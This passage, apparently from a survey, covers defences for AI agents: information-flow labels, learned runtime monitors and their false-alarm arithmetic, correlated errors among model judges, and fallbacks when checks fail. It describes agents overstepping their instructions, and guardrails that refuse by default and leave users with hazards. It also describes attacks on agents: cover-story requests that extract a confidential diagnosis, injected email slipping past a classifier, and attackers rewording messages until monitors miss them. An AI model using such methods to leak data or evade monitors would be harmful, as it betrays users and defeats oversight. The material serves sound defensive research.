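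*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES into a system called Prudentia, whose planning model has access to the labels and the policies. The model can avoid opening a variable it does not need, or ask the user to endorse the contents, which raises them from untrusted to trusted. For example, a harmless email might list ten jobs, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again, whereas approving each call would take ten interruptions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

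Kolluri and colleagues also point out a flaw in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually tested protected agents without human help and compared them with unprotected agents whose actions a person would have to approve in a real product. An agent with flow control may complete fewer tasks alone but still save work if the alternative is for a user to repeatedly approve actions.

When a check blocks a call, APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues describe, searches for a permitted way to continue. An authority, such as a manager or a fixed rule, can approve that exact call without changing any label. A registered program can remove the sensitive parts of the data. The agent can also open a temporary branch, a copy of itself that reads the untrusted material and may return only values of a fixed form.

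For example, suppose a support agent has to read a public page of bug reports and then update an internal database. Reading the page directly would make the agent's context untrusted and block the update. Instead, the agent opens a branch, which reads the page and returns a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. APPA checks that these values have the right form and discards the branch, along with any instructions on the page. An attacker could still have chosen a false severity level, as with FIDES's yes-or-no answers, so whoever configures APPA has to decide whether to trust such values.

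APPA also checks the label that a call would produce, not only the agent's current label. This matters for tools that read and send data in one step, such as one in the tests that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A monitor that checked only the agent's current label would allow this call, because the label would not change until after the ledger had been sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on two benchmarks and recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 protected episodes. The agents completed 64% to 77% of the tasks on AgentThreatBench, which covers memory poisoning, hijacking and data theft, and 87% to 91% on a set of longer office workflows. When the researchers removed the suggested remedies, completion of the office workflows with one model fell from 88% to 35%, still with no successful attacks. The remedies therefore account for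 much of APPA's usefulness. APPA also far outperformed two versions of FIDES on these workflows, but the comparison is weak because the researchers wrote the FIDES policies themselves, and the policies did not include several of the rules that the workflows tested.

**Checking the whole plan first.** In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language that makes every dependency visible. Software follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break a policy. The software also tracks control flow, so a step that runs only when a secret condition holds inherits the condition's label. SPA can therefore reject the calendar agent's telltale notice to Bob, which explicit secrecy permits.

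SPA also keeps labels on stored results between requests. Suppose a user asks the agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, then asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planning model sees only a description of the saved invoice. The account number still carries its untrusted label when the plan runs, so SPA refuses to use it for a payment that requires trusted details.

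With GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, flow control reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Over half of the plans failed the label check, usually because they fed the result of one tool into another that required trusted input. Without flow control, planning in advance had already limited attacks to four successes in 949 attempts, and flow control prevented those four. On this evidence, most of SPA's protection against the benchmark's attacks comes from never showing tool results to the planner. The labels would matter more against attacks that plant a false value without giving an instruction, but the benchmark barely tests these.

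**Permissions based on provenance.** *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a record of where each value came from with permissions drawn from the user's request. Just before a tool runs, the software freezes the call's arguments, looks up their origins and works out what the call would change. It compares those changes with a permission that limits purpose, resources and budget and has an expiry time. Only the user's authenticated request can create this permission, so text on a web page cannot widen it.

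PACE's guarantee is much weaker than non-interference, which its developers use as a point of comparison and do not claim to achieve. PACE can detect a secret re-encoded in one of a fixed set of ways, but it can miss one that has been paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. The proof covers a version that keeps every block the provenance check requires. The version used in the experiments can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorises it, which makes it more useful but gives up part of the guarantee. Across eight benchmarks, the tested version had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an unprotected agent. None of 30 attacks adapted to the defence succeeded, but this sample is too small to rule out a true success rate of up to about 10%.

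These systems were tested with different models and tasks, so their scores cannot be used to rank them. They all indicate that an agent that handles outside data needs some authorised way to relax a restriction.

### When the model decides whether a rule applies

A company could tell the model its privacy rules instead of using labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when someone tries to get around the rules without prompt injection.

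In one scenario, Jane's agent holds a confidential diagnosis of a man called Mark, and his former wife, Emily, wants it. The strictest published prompt they examined sets out a procedure. When someone requests information, the agent must check the person's identity, ask Mark for consent and wait for his answer. Shim and colleagues designed three attacks that keep the agent from noticing that anyone has requested information:

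- Emily shares a page for joint notes and leaves a blank section for the agent to fill in.
- She shares a page that mixes true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to tidy it by deleting the false ones. The statements that remain are true.
- She emails the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page tells it to write the details there.

Under this prompt, the agent leaked 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items respectively. Earlier attacks, which the prompt's developers used to refine it, extracted only 1.9% to 3.0%. The procedure was sound, but the model decided when to start it. The deletion attack is also a practical example of leaking data through the choice of action, since the agent never writes a sensitive word.

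Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, moves that decision into software. Sensitive records are labelled with their owner, and an interceptor checks every call that writes or shares something, whatever the agent's reason for making it. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output and returns "safe" or "blocked". This model is not given the conversation, so Emily's cover story cannot influence it. Leakage fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2% on the three attacks and was at most 3.3% on any attack in the study. In a smaller trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack obtained 34.7% of the items from an agent protected only by another model's advice, and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

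The agent with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence. In a version of the test where the owner would consent to sharing if asked, it passed on only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences measured. It shared less because it asked for consent less often. A retailer might accept that for a stranger's address, but a doctor's office could hardly use a system that failed to pass on two-thirds of its authorised referrals.

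### Mistaken declassification

Declassification means deliberately moving data from a stricter label to a looser one. Every useful system needs some version of it. For example, a customer has to receive a delivery date even if the software calculated it from a confidential contract with the courier. But if the software authorises a release by mistake, the labels no longer protect that data, because every later check treats it as public.

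In FlowSeal, a learned monitor makes this decision by answering "safe" or "blocked". Shim and colleagues prove that no protected data reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the monitor errs, so its error rate limits the guarantee. When they replaced the monitor with a rule that always answered "safe", leakage under the shared-page attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When the rule always answered "blocked", the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. Paraphrases are the monitor's main weakness, and Shim and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also split one fact across several innocent-looking messages.

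Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of Prudentia and prefer to have the user approve the particular message, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. For example, a user who tells Bob about a dentist's appointment has not agreed to tell the whole company. Each APPA ruling likewise covers one exact call and leaves the data's label unchanged, so a mistaken approval releases the data only once.

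Errors in trust labels can be just as damaging. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injected instructions in it. This would let the system complete many tasks that its policies would otherwise block, but EchoLeak's email got past this kind of classifier. If the classifier missed an injection, FIDES would still enforce its policies correctly, but it would treat the malicious document as trusted.

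### The cost of labels

Somebody has to supply the labels. For email, software can make a reasonable guess by treating the sender and recipients as the authorised readers, as Costa and colleagues do, although the recipients may have shared the message more widely. An old folder of contracts has no such list of readers. The software also doesn't come with rules for release or the authority to grant exceptions, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, lists alongside accurate labels among the things that flow control depends on.

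Developers also have to decide how finely to label data. If the retailer gives a whole order record one label, the friend's address makes the entire record off-limits to the customer. If it labels each field, FIDES can hide the address and still show the model the order's contents. Free text has no fields to label separately, so if a customer mentions a neighbour's illness in a complaint about a late parcel, a label on the complaint can't distinguish that sentence from the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the choice of granularity as an open problem and proposes softer labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. Such estimates would again make the system more useful but its protection less certain.

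A company can start using APPA before it has labelled all its tools. APPA marks data from an unlabelled tool as unknown and lets the agent work with it until an action depends on the missing label. A registered program or person must then supply the label, or APPA refuses the action. The company can therefore start by labelling the tools that send data out or spend money. Postponing the rest is sensible, but someone still has to label it eventually, and a label supplied in a hurry may be wrong.

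Databases could provide some labels automatically because, unlike a language model, a database can determine exactly which rows contributed to each row of a result. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) uses this to enforce flow policies inside the database. One policy removes any line of a public report that draws on data from fewer than three people. It works by rewriting the agent's query, and in early tests it added almost no time to most queries. The retailer could use a similar policy to keep the friend's address out of any result meant for the customer, without relying on the agent's developers to remember the rule. Exact tracking ends when a result enters a model's context, and from then on the software has to use the join rule or an estimate.

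## Runtime monitors that estimate risk

Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle sparks when she switches it on, and the retailer's agent replies that this is normal and will stop after a few days. Rules about the order of tool calls or the disclosure of private data would not catch this reply. Blocking the phrase "this is normal" would miss the same bad advice in other words, and would also block harmless replies, such as one about a late parcel. Catching the failure requires judging what the message means in context. Only a person or another model can do that, so an automated check has to be a learned monitor, which errs at some rate.

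### What monitors read

A learned monitor converts its input into a score, such as an estimated probability that a conversation is safe, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Designers can choose among several sources for that input.

| What the monitor reads | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The input, such as a customer's message | Can act before the model runs | Cannot tell what the model will do |
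| The output, as the model writes it | Judges what the recipient would see | Usually needs a second model, which adds cost and delay |
| Hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally | Very cheap, and available before an action | Depends on the particular version of the model |
| The history of actions | Can detect harm that builds up over several steps | May include text that an attacker wrote |

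Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of what the model will do.

A monitor of hidden states is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on those states. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that capturing the hidden states of a model with seven billion parameters added no measurable delay to a single request. A monitor that is a full language model can take seconds. Designers also have to consider detection delay, how far a run has gone when the alarm comes. An alarm halfway through drafting an email is early enough if the software has not sent it, but in a live chat the customer may already have read the bad advice.

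Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that relies on a learned monitor. According to Anthropic, fixed rules first block certain actions or require the agent to ask the user, and a classifier then evaluates the remaining tool calls. *Claude Code Auto Mode* explains that this classifier does not receive the agent's own text or the results of its tools, so instructions hidden in a file cannot reach it directly. The drawback is that a similar monitor at the retailer would not receive the order record that shows whose address is in an email.

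### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare in most pipelines, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the retailer's agent takes a million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
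|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, which is under 1%. In general, if a share π of actions is harmful, the monitor detects a share d of those, and it raises false alarms on a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on how common malicious requests are, as well as on the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. People who hear only "95% detection and 1% false alarms" tend to assume that an alarm is probably right, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. To guard against it, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors designed to predict harmful behaviour, calculates how many alarms would be real if 8% of requests were malicious.

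That share is much higher than the retailer's, which makes monitors look better. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language-model judge that detected 95.4% of misbehaving agents and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the agents in the test misbehaved, about 60% of the judge's alarms were real. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1 in 10,000 agents misbehaved, as in the retailer's case, only about one alarm in 590 would be real.

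If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing the retailer's 10,094 alarms takes about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks, with roughly 105 false alarms for every real one. People are bad at this kind of review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In Anthropic's tests, as described by the software site Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the retailer's reviewer recognised half of the real alarms, the monitor and reviewer together would stop about 48 of the 100 harmful actions, although the monitor detects 95.

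Whether the reviews are worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss would do. The retailer pays for about 106 reviews to find one harmful action, so the monitor saves money only if that action would have cost more than the reviews. A leaked address may cost that much, but a £5 refund hardly would. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar calculation for language models that audit other models' work. Giving the auditor a detailed record of how the work was done cut its misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of sound and flawed items, the record was worth including only if a miss did at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

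Designers can reduce false alarms by adding a second, more careful stage that checks whatever the first one flags. In Anthropic's figures for auto mode, reported by the blog gu-log (2026), the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. But it raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. At these rates, the retailer would get about 4,000 false alarms and 83 real ones per million actions, so 2% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the retailer would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, roughly the rate of harmful actions.

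Error rates also depend on the test cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and wrongly flagged 20% of the authorised actions.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows that a company can keep the number of alarms manageable. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system examined tens of millions of runs in five months and sent about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, to human reviewers. It also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, though nobody knows how many incidents both the monitor and the employees missed.

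### Setting the threshold by conformal risk control

A monitor's designers have to choose a threshold before they know how well that threshold will work on new conversations. They could test several on past data and pick one with an acceptable false-alarm rate, but that rate may be low by luck. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, corrects for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use it in a simple monitor, the CRC Monitor, in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*.

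The CRC Monitor receives a score after each step of an output, with lower scores meaning more danger, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. Its designers need calibration data, which here means n past outputs known to be harmless. For each candidate threshold, they count k(λ), the number of these outputs that would have set off an alarm at any step. If ε is the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, they choose the largest λ for which

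(k(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Suppose the retailer has 999 harmless conversations and accepts false alarms on 1% of new ones. The rule allows at most nine false alarms in the calibration data, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. If the next harmless conversation comes from the same source as these 999 and all 1,000 are ranked by their lowest scores, the new one is equally likely to take any place. It sets off an alarm only if it is among the lowest ten. Poor scores make the monitor miss more harmful conversations, but they do not raise its expected false-alarm rate above the limit.

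The limit holds on average over possible sets of calibration data, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that causes too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but requires a more cautious threshold. Gao calculates the minimum data needed for this kind of guarantee. If the calibration data contain no false alarms, a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent harmless cases and a 10% limit requires 29. By the same formula, a limit of 1 in 10,000, the rate at which half the retailer's alarms would be real, requires about 30,000 cases.

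The same method can limit missed detections instead. Designers then calibrate on harmful outputs, choose the smallest threshold that meets the limit, and accept the resulting number of false alarms. The retailer may have only a handful of real leaks to calibrate on. It could stage more, but staged leaks may not resemble real ones.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the CRC Monitor with e-valuator, a more complex system that trains a separate estimator for each step and uses the whole history of scores. In one experiment, both monitors were tested on detecting wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B. Haiku solved 90% of the problems and Mistral solved 26%. A separate model scored each step. The CRC Monitor kept its average false-alarm rate within the chosen limits, while one version of e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. Other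 experiments used conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies (Red Teaming) and a set of harmful and harmless texts called FineHarm.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, gives the results at a 20% limit on false alarms.

| Test | Bad outputs caught, CRC Monitor | Bad outputs caught, e-valuator | Share of output before alarm, CRC Monitor | Share of output before alarm, e-valuator |
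|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice between the two monitors. The scores on FineHarm came from a model trained for exactly that task, while those on Red Teaming came from a general-purpose safety classifier. No monitor reached 80% detection on Red Teaming at any limit. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scoring model for Mistral's mathematics with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation, detection at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

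These tests contain far more bad outputs than a retailer would see. At the 20% limit, about 92% of the alarms on Mistral's solutions would be real, because Mistral was usually wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5, with almost the same detection rate, only about 29% would be. Conformal calibration gives designers a reliable false-alarm rate, but whether that rate is acceptable still depends on how common bad outputs are.

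**Counting alarms per run.** Schirmer and colleagues count at most one false alarm per output, however many steps it has. If a designer instead calibrates each step separately, false alarms accumulate over the run. Gao points out that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate at each step will stop 40% of harmless ten-step runs and 64% of twenty-step ones if the errors are independent.

Gao also shows that AUROC, a common measure of monitors, is a poor guide to how well they work as alarms. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe that predicted whether an agent would obey injected instructions had an AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts, because a few harmless cases scored higher than all of them.

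### When deployment stops resembling calibration

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration data and the new data could be shuffled together without changing the probabilities. In practice, the retailer's future conversations must resemble its past ones, and an unusual Christmas season could break this assumption. In Gao's test, thresholds calibrated for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks, although the agent and the monitors had not changed. For the probe with the 18.7% rate, Gao estimates that the probability of a result at least this bad by chance is about 0.2%.

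Attackers deliberately break the assumption. They can rewrite a message until the monitor scores it as safe, so their messages do not come from the same source as any calibration data. This mainly affects the limit on missed detections. Harmless customers write as before, so the false-alarm rate can stay where the designers set it while the monitor misses every attack. A dashboard that displays only the false-alarm rate would not reveal the problem. *OSCS* proposes a method for limiting the share of malicious requests that a system accepts when no malicious examples are available for calibration. The method estimates from the incoming stream what benign requests look like. It still depends on malicious requests looking different from benign ones, and attackers try to remove that difference.

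Updates to the monitored model are a less dramatic cause of the same problem. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of two small open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, caused a large drop in AUROC (at least 0.05) in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused drops that large in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 8% for probes that detected when a model should refuse.

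The probes were easy to repair. Retraining them recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information was still in the hidden states but had moved. Duan then realigned the old probes using unlabelled examples, which repaired all 111 failures in a targeted test. A company that runs its own model can therefore check and repair its probes after each update, but one that rents a model may not know when an update happens. Some models also keep learning while in use, and Khosravi and Huo (2026) note in *Conformal Selective Acting* that methods calibrated once in advance cannot keep their guarantee in that setting.

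### Two monitors with the same blind spot

A second monitor can catch harmful actions that the first misses. If each monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). Safety engineers distrust this calculation because a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, which is called common-cause failure. For example, a flood can stop a pump and its backup if both are in the same basement.

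Suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as an unusual phrasing that neither has encountered. Then 1% of harmful actions pass both monitors because of that cause. Each monitor also misses another 4% for unrelated reasons, and these misses coincide in 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of cases. The total is about 1.2%, nearly five times the 0.25% expected if all misses were independent. A third monitor with the same weakness would only reduce the total to about 1.0%, because it would also miss the shared 1%.

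An equivalent formula uses the correlation between the monitors' errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the extra from errors that tend to coincide. They tested 15 open models on five sets of factual claims and similar questions. With the models' written answers, ρ averaged 0.25, and pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, compared with 9.3% if their errors had been independent. If two monitors that each miss 5% had the same correlation, they would jointly miss about 1.4%. That is only an illustration, since judging factual claims differs from spotting harmful actions.

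Buying the second monitor from a different company, as is often suggested, may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing probes from different model families reduced their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

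Other studies have also found that models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For individual human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

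Kim and colleagues also found that a model judging another model's answers marks a wrong answer as correct whenever the judge would have made the same mistake. The judge therefore overrates weaker models, especially ones from its own provider. If the retailer's agent and monitor both wrongly treat sparking as common in new kettles, the monitor will approve the agent's reply.

### Panels of model judges

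Some designers ask many models and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. The usual formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges with average error correlation φ is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. On two related tests, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

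*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

Average correlations can understate the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, collected answers from 67 models and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. The observed figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and newer models would probably solve some of them. But whichever models are used, a vote that selects one of their answers is wrong whenever all the answers are wrong.

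A safety monitor doesn't have to follow the majority. The retailer could block an email if any judge objects, which would catch problems that only one judge notices but also raise more false alarms. If two judges each object to 1% of harmless actions, together they could raise nearly 20,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Correlation between the judges lowers that total a little, because judges that object to the same harmless emails add fewer new alarms.

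In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) report much better results from a panel of models with assigned roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. Their system reviews changes that an agent proposes to a company's computing infrastructure, such as deleting old backups. Between two and seven models examine each change, depending on how much damage the change could do, and certain roles can veto it. The system weights each model's vote by its past reliability.

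When the agent's own model reviewed its proposals, it approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones and rejected 8.7% of the safe ones. The full panel approved 0.3% of the unsafe proposals and rejected 3.1% of the safe ones. A panel of copies of one model approved 21.0% of the unsafe proposals, slightly worse than the single reviewer. A panel that kept the different models but gave them only generic roles approved 14.8%. Median review times ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds.

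These results seem to conflict with Kohli's, but the judges in the two studies did different work. Kohli asked every judge the same question about the same text. In He and Yu's study, each judge had different instructions and access to different records, so a backup reviewer would look for the last usable copy of a database even if the security auditor did not. Giving judges different questions and evidence may matter more than using judges from different companies.

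However, the 0.3% figure is probably optimistic. He and Yu generated the 500 test changes from templates, and the hazards, such as deletion of the only backup, closely match the reviewers' roles. A hazard outside every role would be a common cause of failure for the whole panel. The panel of copies also used a compact model, so some of its poor performance may be due to that model's lower ability. In a simulation with fully correlated errors, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

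For the retailer, the most useful second safeguard is often ordinary code rather than another language model. Code that compares a refund with the price of an order can contain bugs, but a persuasive message from a customer will not change its result. No check this complete exists for the reply about the sparking kettle. A second model could be given the manufacturer's safety notices and asked only whether the reply contradicts them, so that its errors would at least be likely to differ from the first model's.

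## What the system does when a check fails

Suppose a customer reports that a kettle is sparking, the agent replies that this is normal, and a monitor blocks the reply. The block is correct, but the customer now has no reply, and the kettle is still plugged in. Engineers therefore design each check together with a fallback, which is the simpler behaviour the system switches to when the check fails. A good fallback is harder to find for a software agent than for most machines.

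### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on equipment where a mistake would be dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes its three parts: a capable controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. The capable controller normally runs the system. If the monitor detects danger, it gives control to the trusted controller, whose only action may be to stop the system.

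The system has to switch to the trusted controller before it reaches a state from which that controller cannot recover. Let R be the set of states from which the trusted controller can bring the system back to safety. Before each action, the monitor has to confirm that the next state will still be in R, with some allowance for sensor errors and delays. If the monitor gets this right every time, no mistake by the capable controller can cause an accident.

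Nesti and colleagues tested the design with neural networks as the capable controllers. One test used a rotating arm that balances a pole upright. The trusted controller can catch the pole if it leans a little, but not if it is already falling. The researchers estimated R from the equations of motion with a method that always underestimates the region, so the monitor switches slightly too early and never too late. The other test used a small rover. Equations that cover every danger a rover might meet are hard to write, so the researchers set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. Designers of language-model agents face much the same difficulty.

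The researchers ran the neural network under Linux and kept the monitor and the trusted controller in an isolated environment on the same chip, where a fault or an attack on the Linux side could not reach them. The monitor could also switch to the trusted controller if the neural network answered too late. The retailer's fallback likewise should not depend on the model or the company that runs it. The monitor can later return control to the capable controller, but rapid switching can make a system unstable. One remedy is to set a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away.

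Simplex is attractive for language models because its safety argument concerns the monitor and the fallback, so in principle a company can replace the model without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that the argument still applies to a new model only under certain conditions, which a widely used way of certifying such systems violates.

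*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language-model agents an open question, because these agents fail through reasoning errors rather than broken hardware or faulty logic. That difference seems less important than it sounds, since Simplex works regardless of why the capable controller fails. A bigger obstacle is the lack of a trusted controller, since nobody has a simple, proven program that can answer customers' letters. The boundary of R is also a problem, because nobody can draw it for a whole conversation, though it is obvious for some actions. No fallback can recall an email that a customer has read, so the monitor has to act before the email is sent.

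### Safe states for a software agent

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing a loss. A parked car is in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight has none until it lands. A software agent may or may not have one, depending on what it has already done and who is waiting for it.

| Fallback | When it works | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | The action would break a rule and nothing depends on it | Somebody needed the action, such as a safety warning |
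| Halt the run | The agent is repeating itself or following an attacker's instructions | The agent is halfway through a transaction |
| Read-only mode | Customers mostly need information | The customer needs a change before a deadline, or the danger is a leak |
| Scripted answer | Designers foresaw the situation | The script does not fit, or other software mistakes it for a real result |
| Undo earlier actions | Every change has a reliable inverse | Someone has already acted on the change |
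| Hand over to a person | The decision needs judgement | Nobody answers in time |

Language-model guardrails usually respond to a failed check by refusing. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. Their example is an agent that refuses to steer a car that is speeding toward an obstacle. Refusing to answer the customer with the sparking kettle would similarly leave her with the hazard.

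Stopping a run does the most damage between two steps that belong together. Suppose a customer wants to exchange an order for a different model. The agent cancels the old order, then a check stops the run before the agent places the new one. Each recorded action was allowed, but the customer has no order, and the item they first ordered may have been the last in stock. The retailer can avoid this by checking both steps before either takes effect, or by marking the gap between them as a place where the software must not simply stop.

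In read-only mode, the agent can look up records but cannot change them. This prevents wrong refunds and deletions, but not leaks through an ordinary answer, as in EchoLeak. It also prevents urgent corrections, such as fixing a wrong delivery address an hour before the van leaves.

A scripted answer suits emergencies that designers can predict. For the kettle, the retailer could write "Unplug it and do not use it again" in advance, and send this whenever a monitor blocks a reply to a message about sparks, smoke or burns. Ordinary code can send the script even if the model is unavailable. Recognising the emergency is harder, since a customer might write only that the kettle "makes a funny crackle". Because messages may be misclassified, the cautious choice is a script that does little harm when it doesn't fit the situation.

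A scripted answer must also be recognisable as one. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter ended the run by rejecting a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the data blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures. An operator looking at the same output would have had no reason to suspect that a safeguard had ended the run.

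### When nobody knows whether an action happened

Software often has to recover without knowing what state it is in. The retailer's agent requests a £40 refund, and the connection drops before the payment service replies. The service may or may not have paid. If the agent tries again, the customer may get £80, and if it gives up, she may get nothing.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created such faults deliberately. It ran each task once normally and once with a fault, to separate agents that failed to recover from agents that could not do the task anyway. In the main test, a service made the requested change but its confirmation never arrived. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the tasks without the fault. A rule that re-sent failed requests up to three times produced duplicate changes in 53% of trials. The experimenters imposed this rule, so the 53% reflects the danger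 of automatic retries more than the models' judgement.

The timing of the fault had a large effect on recovery. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered on four multi-step tasks, counting only trials in which the agent could complete the task without a fault. An idempotency key is a code attached to a request so that a service that supports these keys carries out the request only once, even if it arrives several times.

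| Response to the fault | Fault before any change | Fault halfway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Send it again with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then decide | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Half-finished changes were by far the hardest to repair. The 26% that succeeded all came from one cloud deployment task, where the agent could see that the new service already existed and continue from there. In another task, the interrupted program left a lock file that blocked every later attempt, and the recovery method had no permitted way to remove it. An agent therefore needs to be able to see the damage and have a permitted way to repair it.

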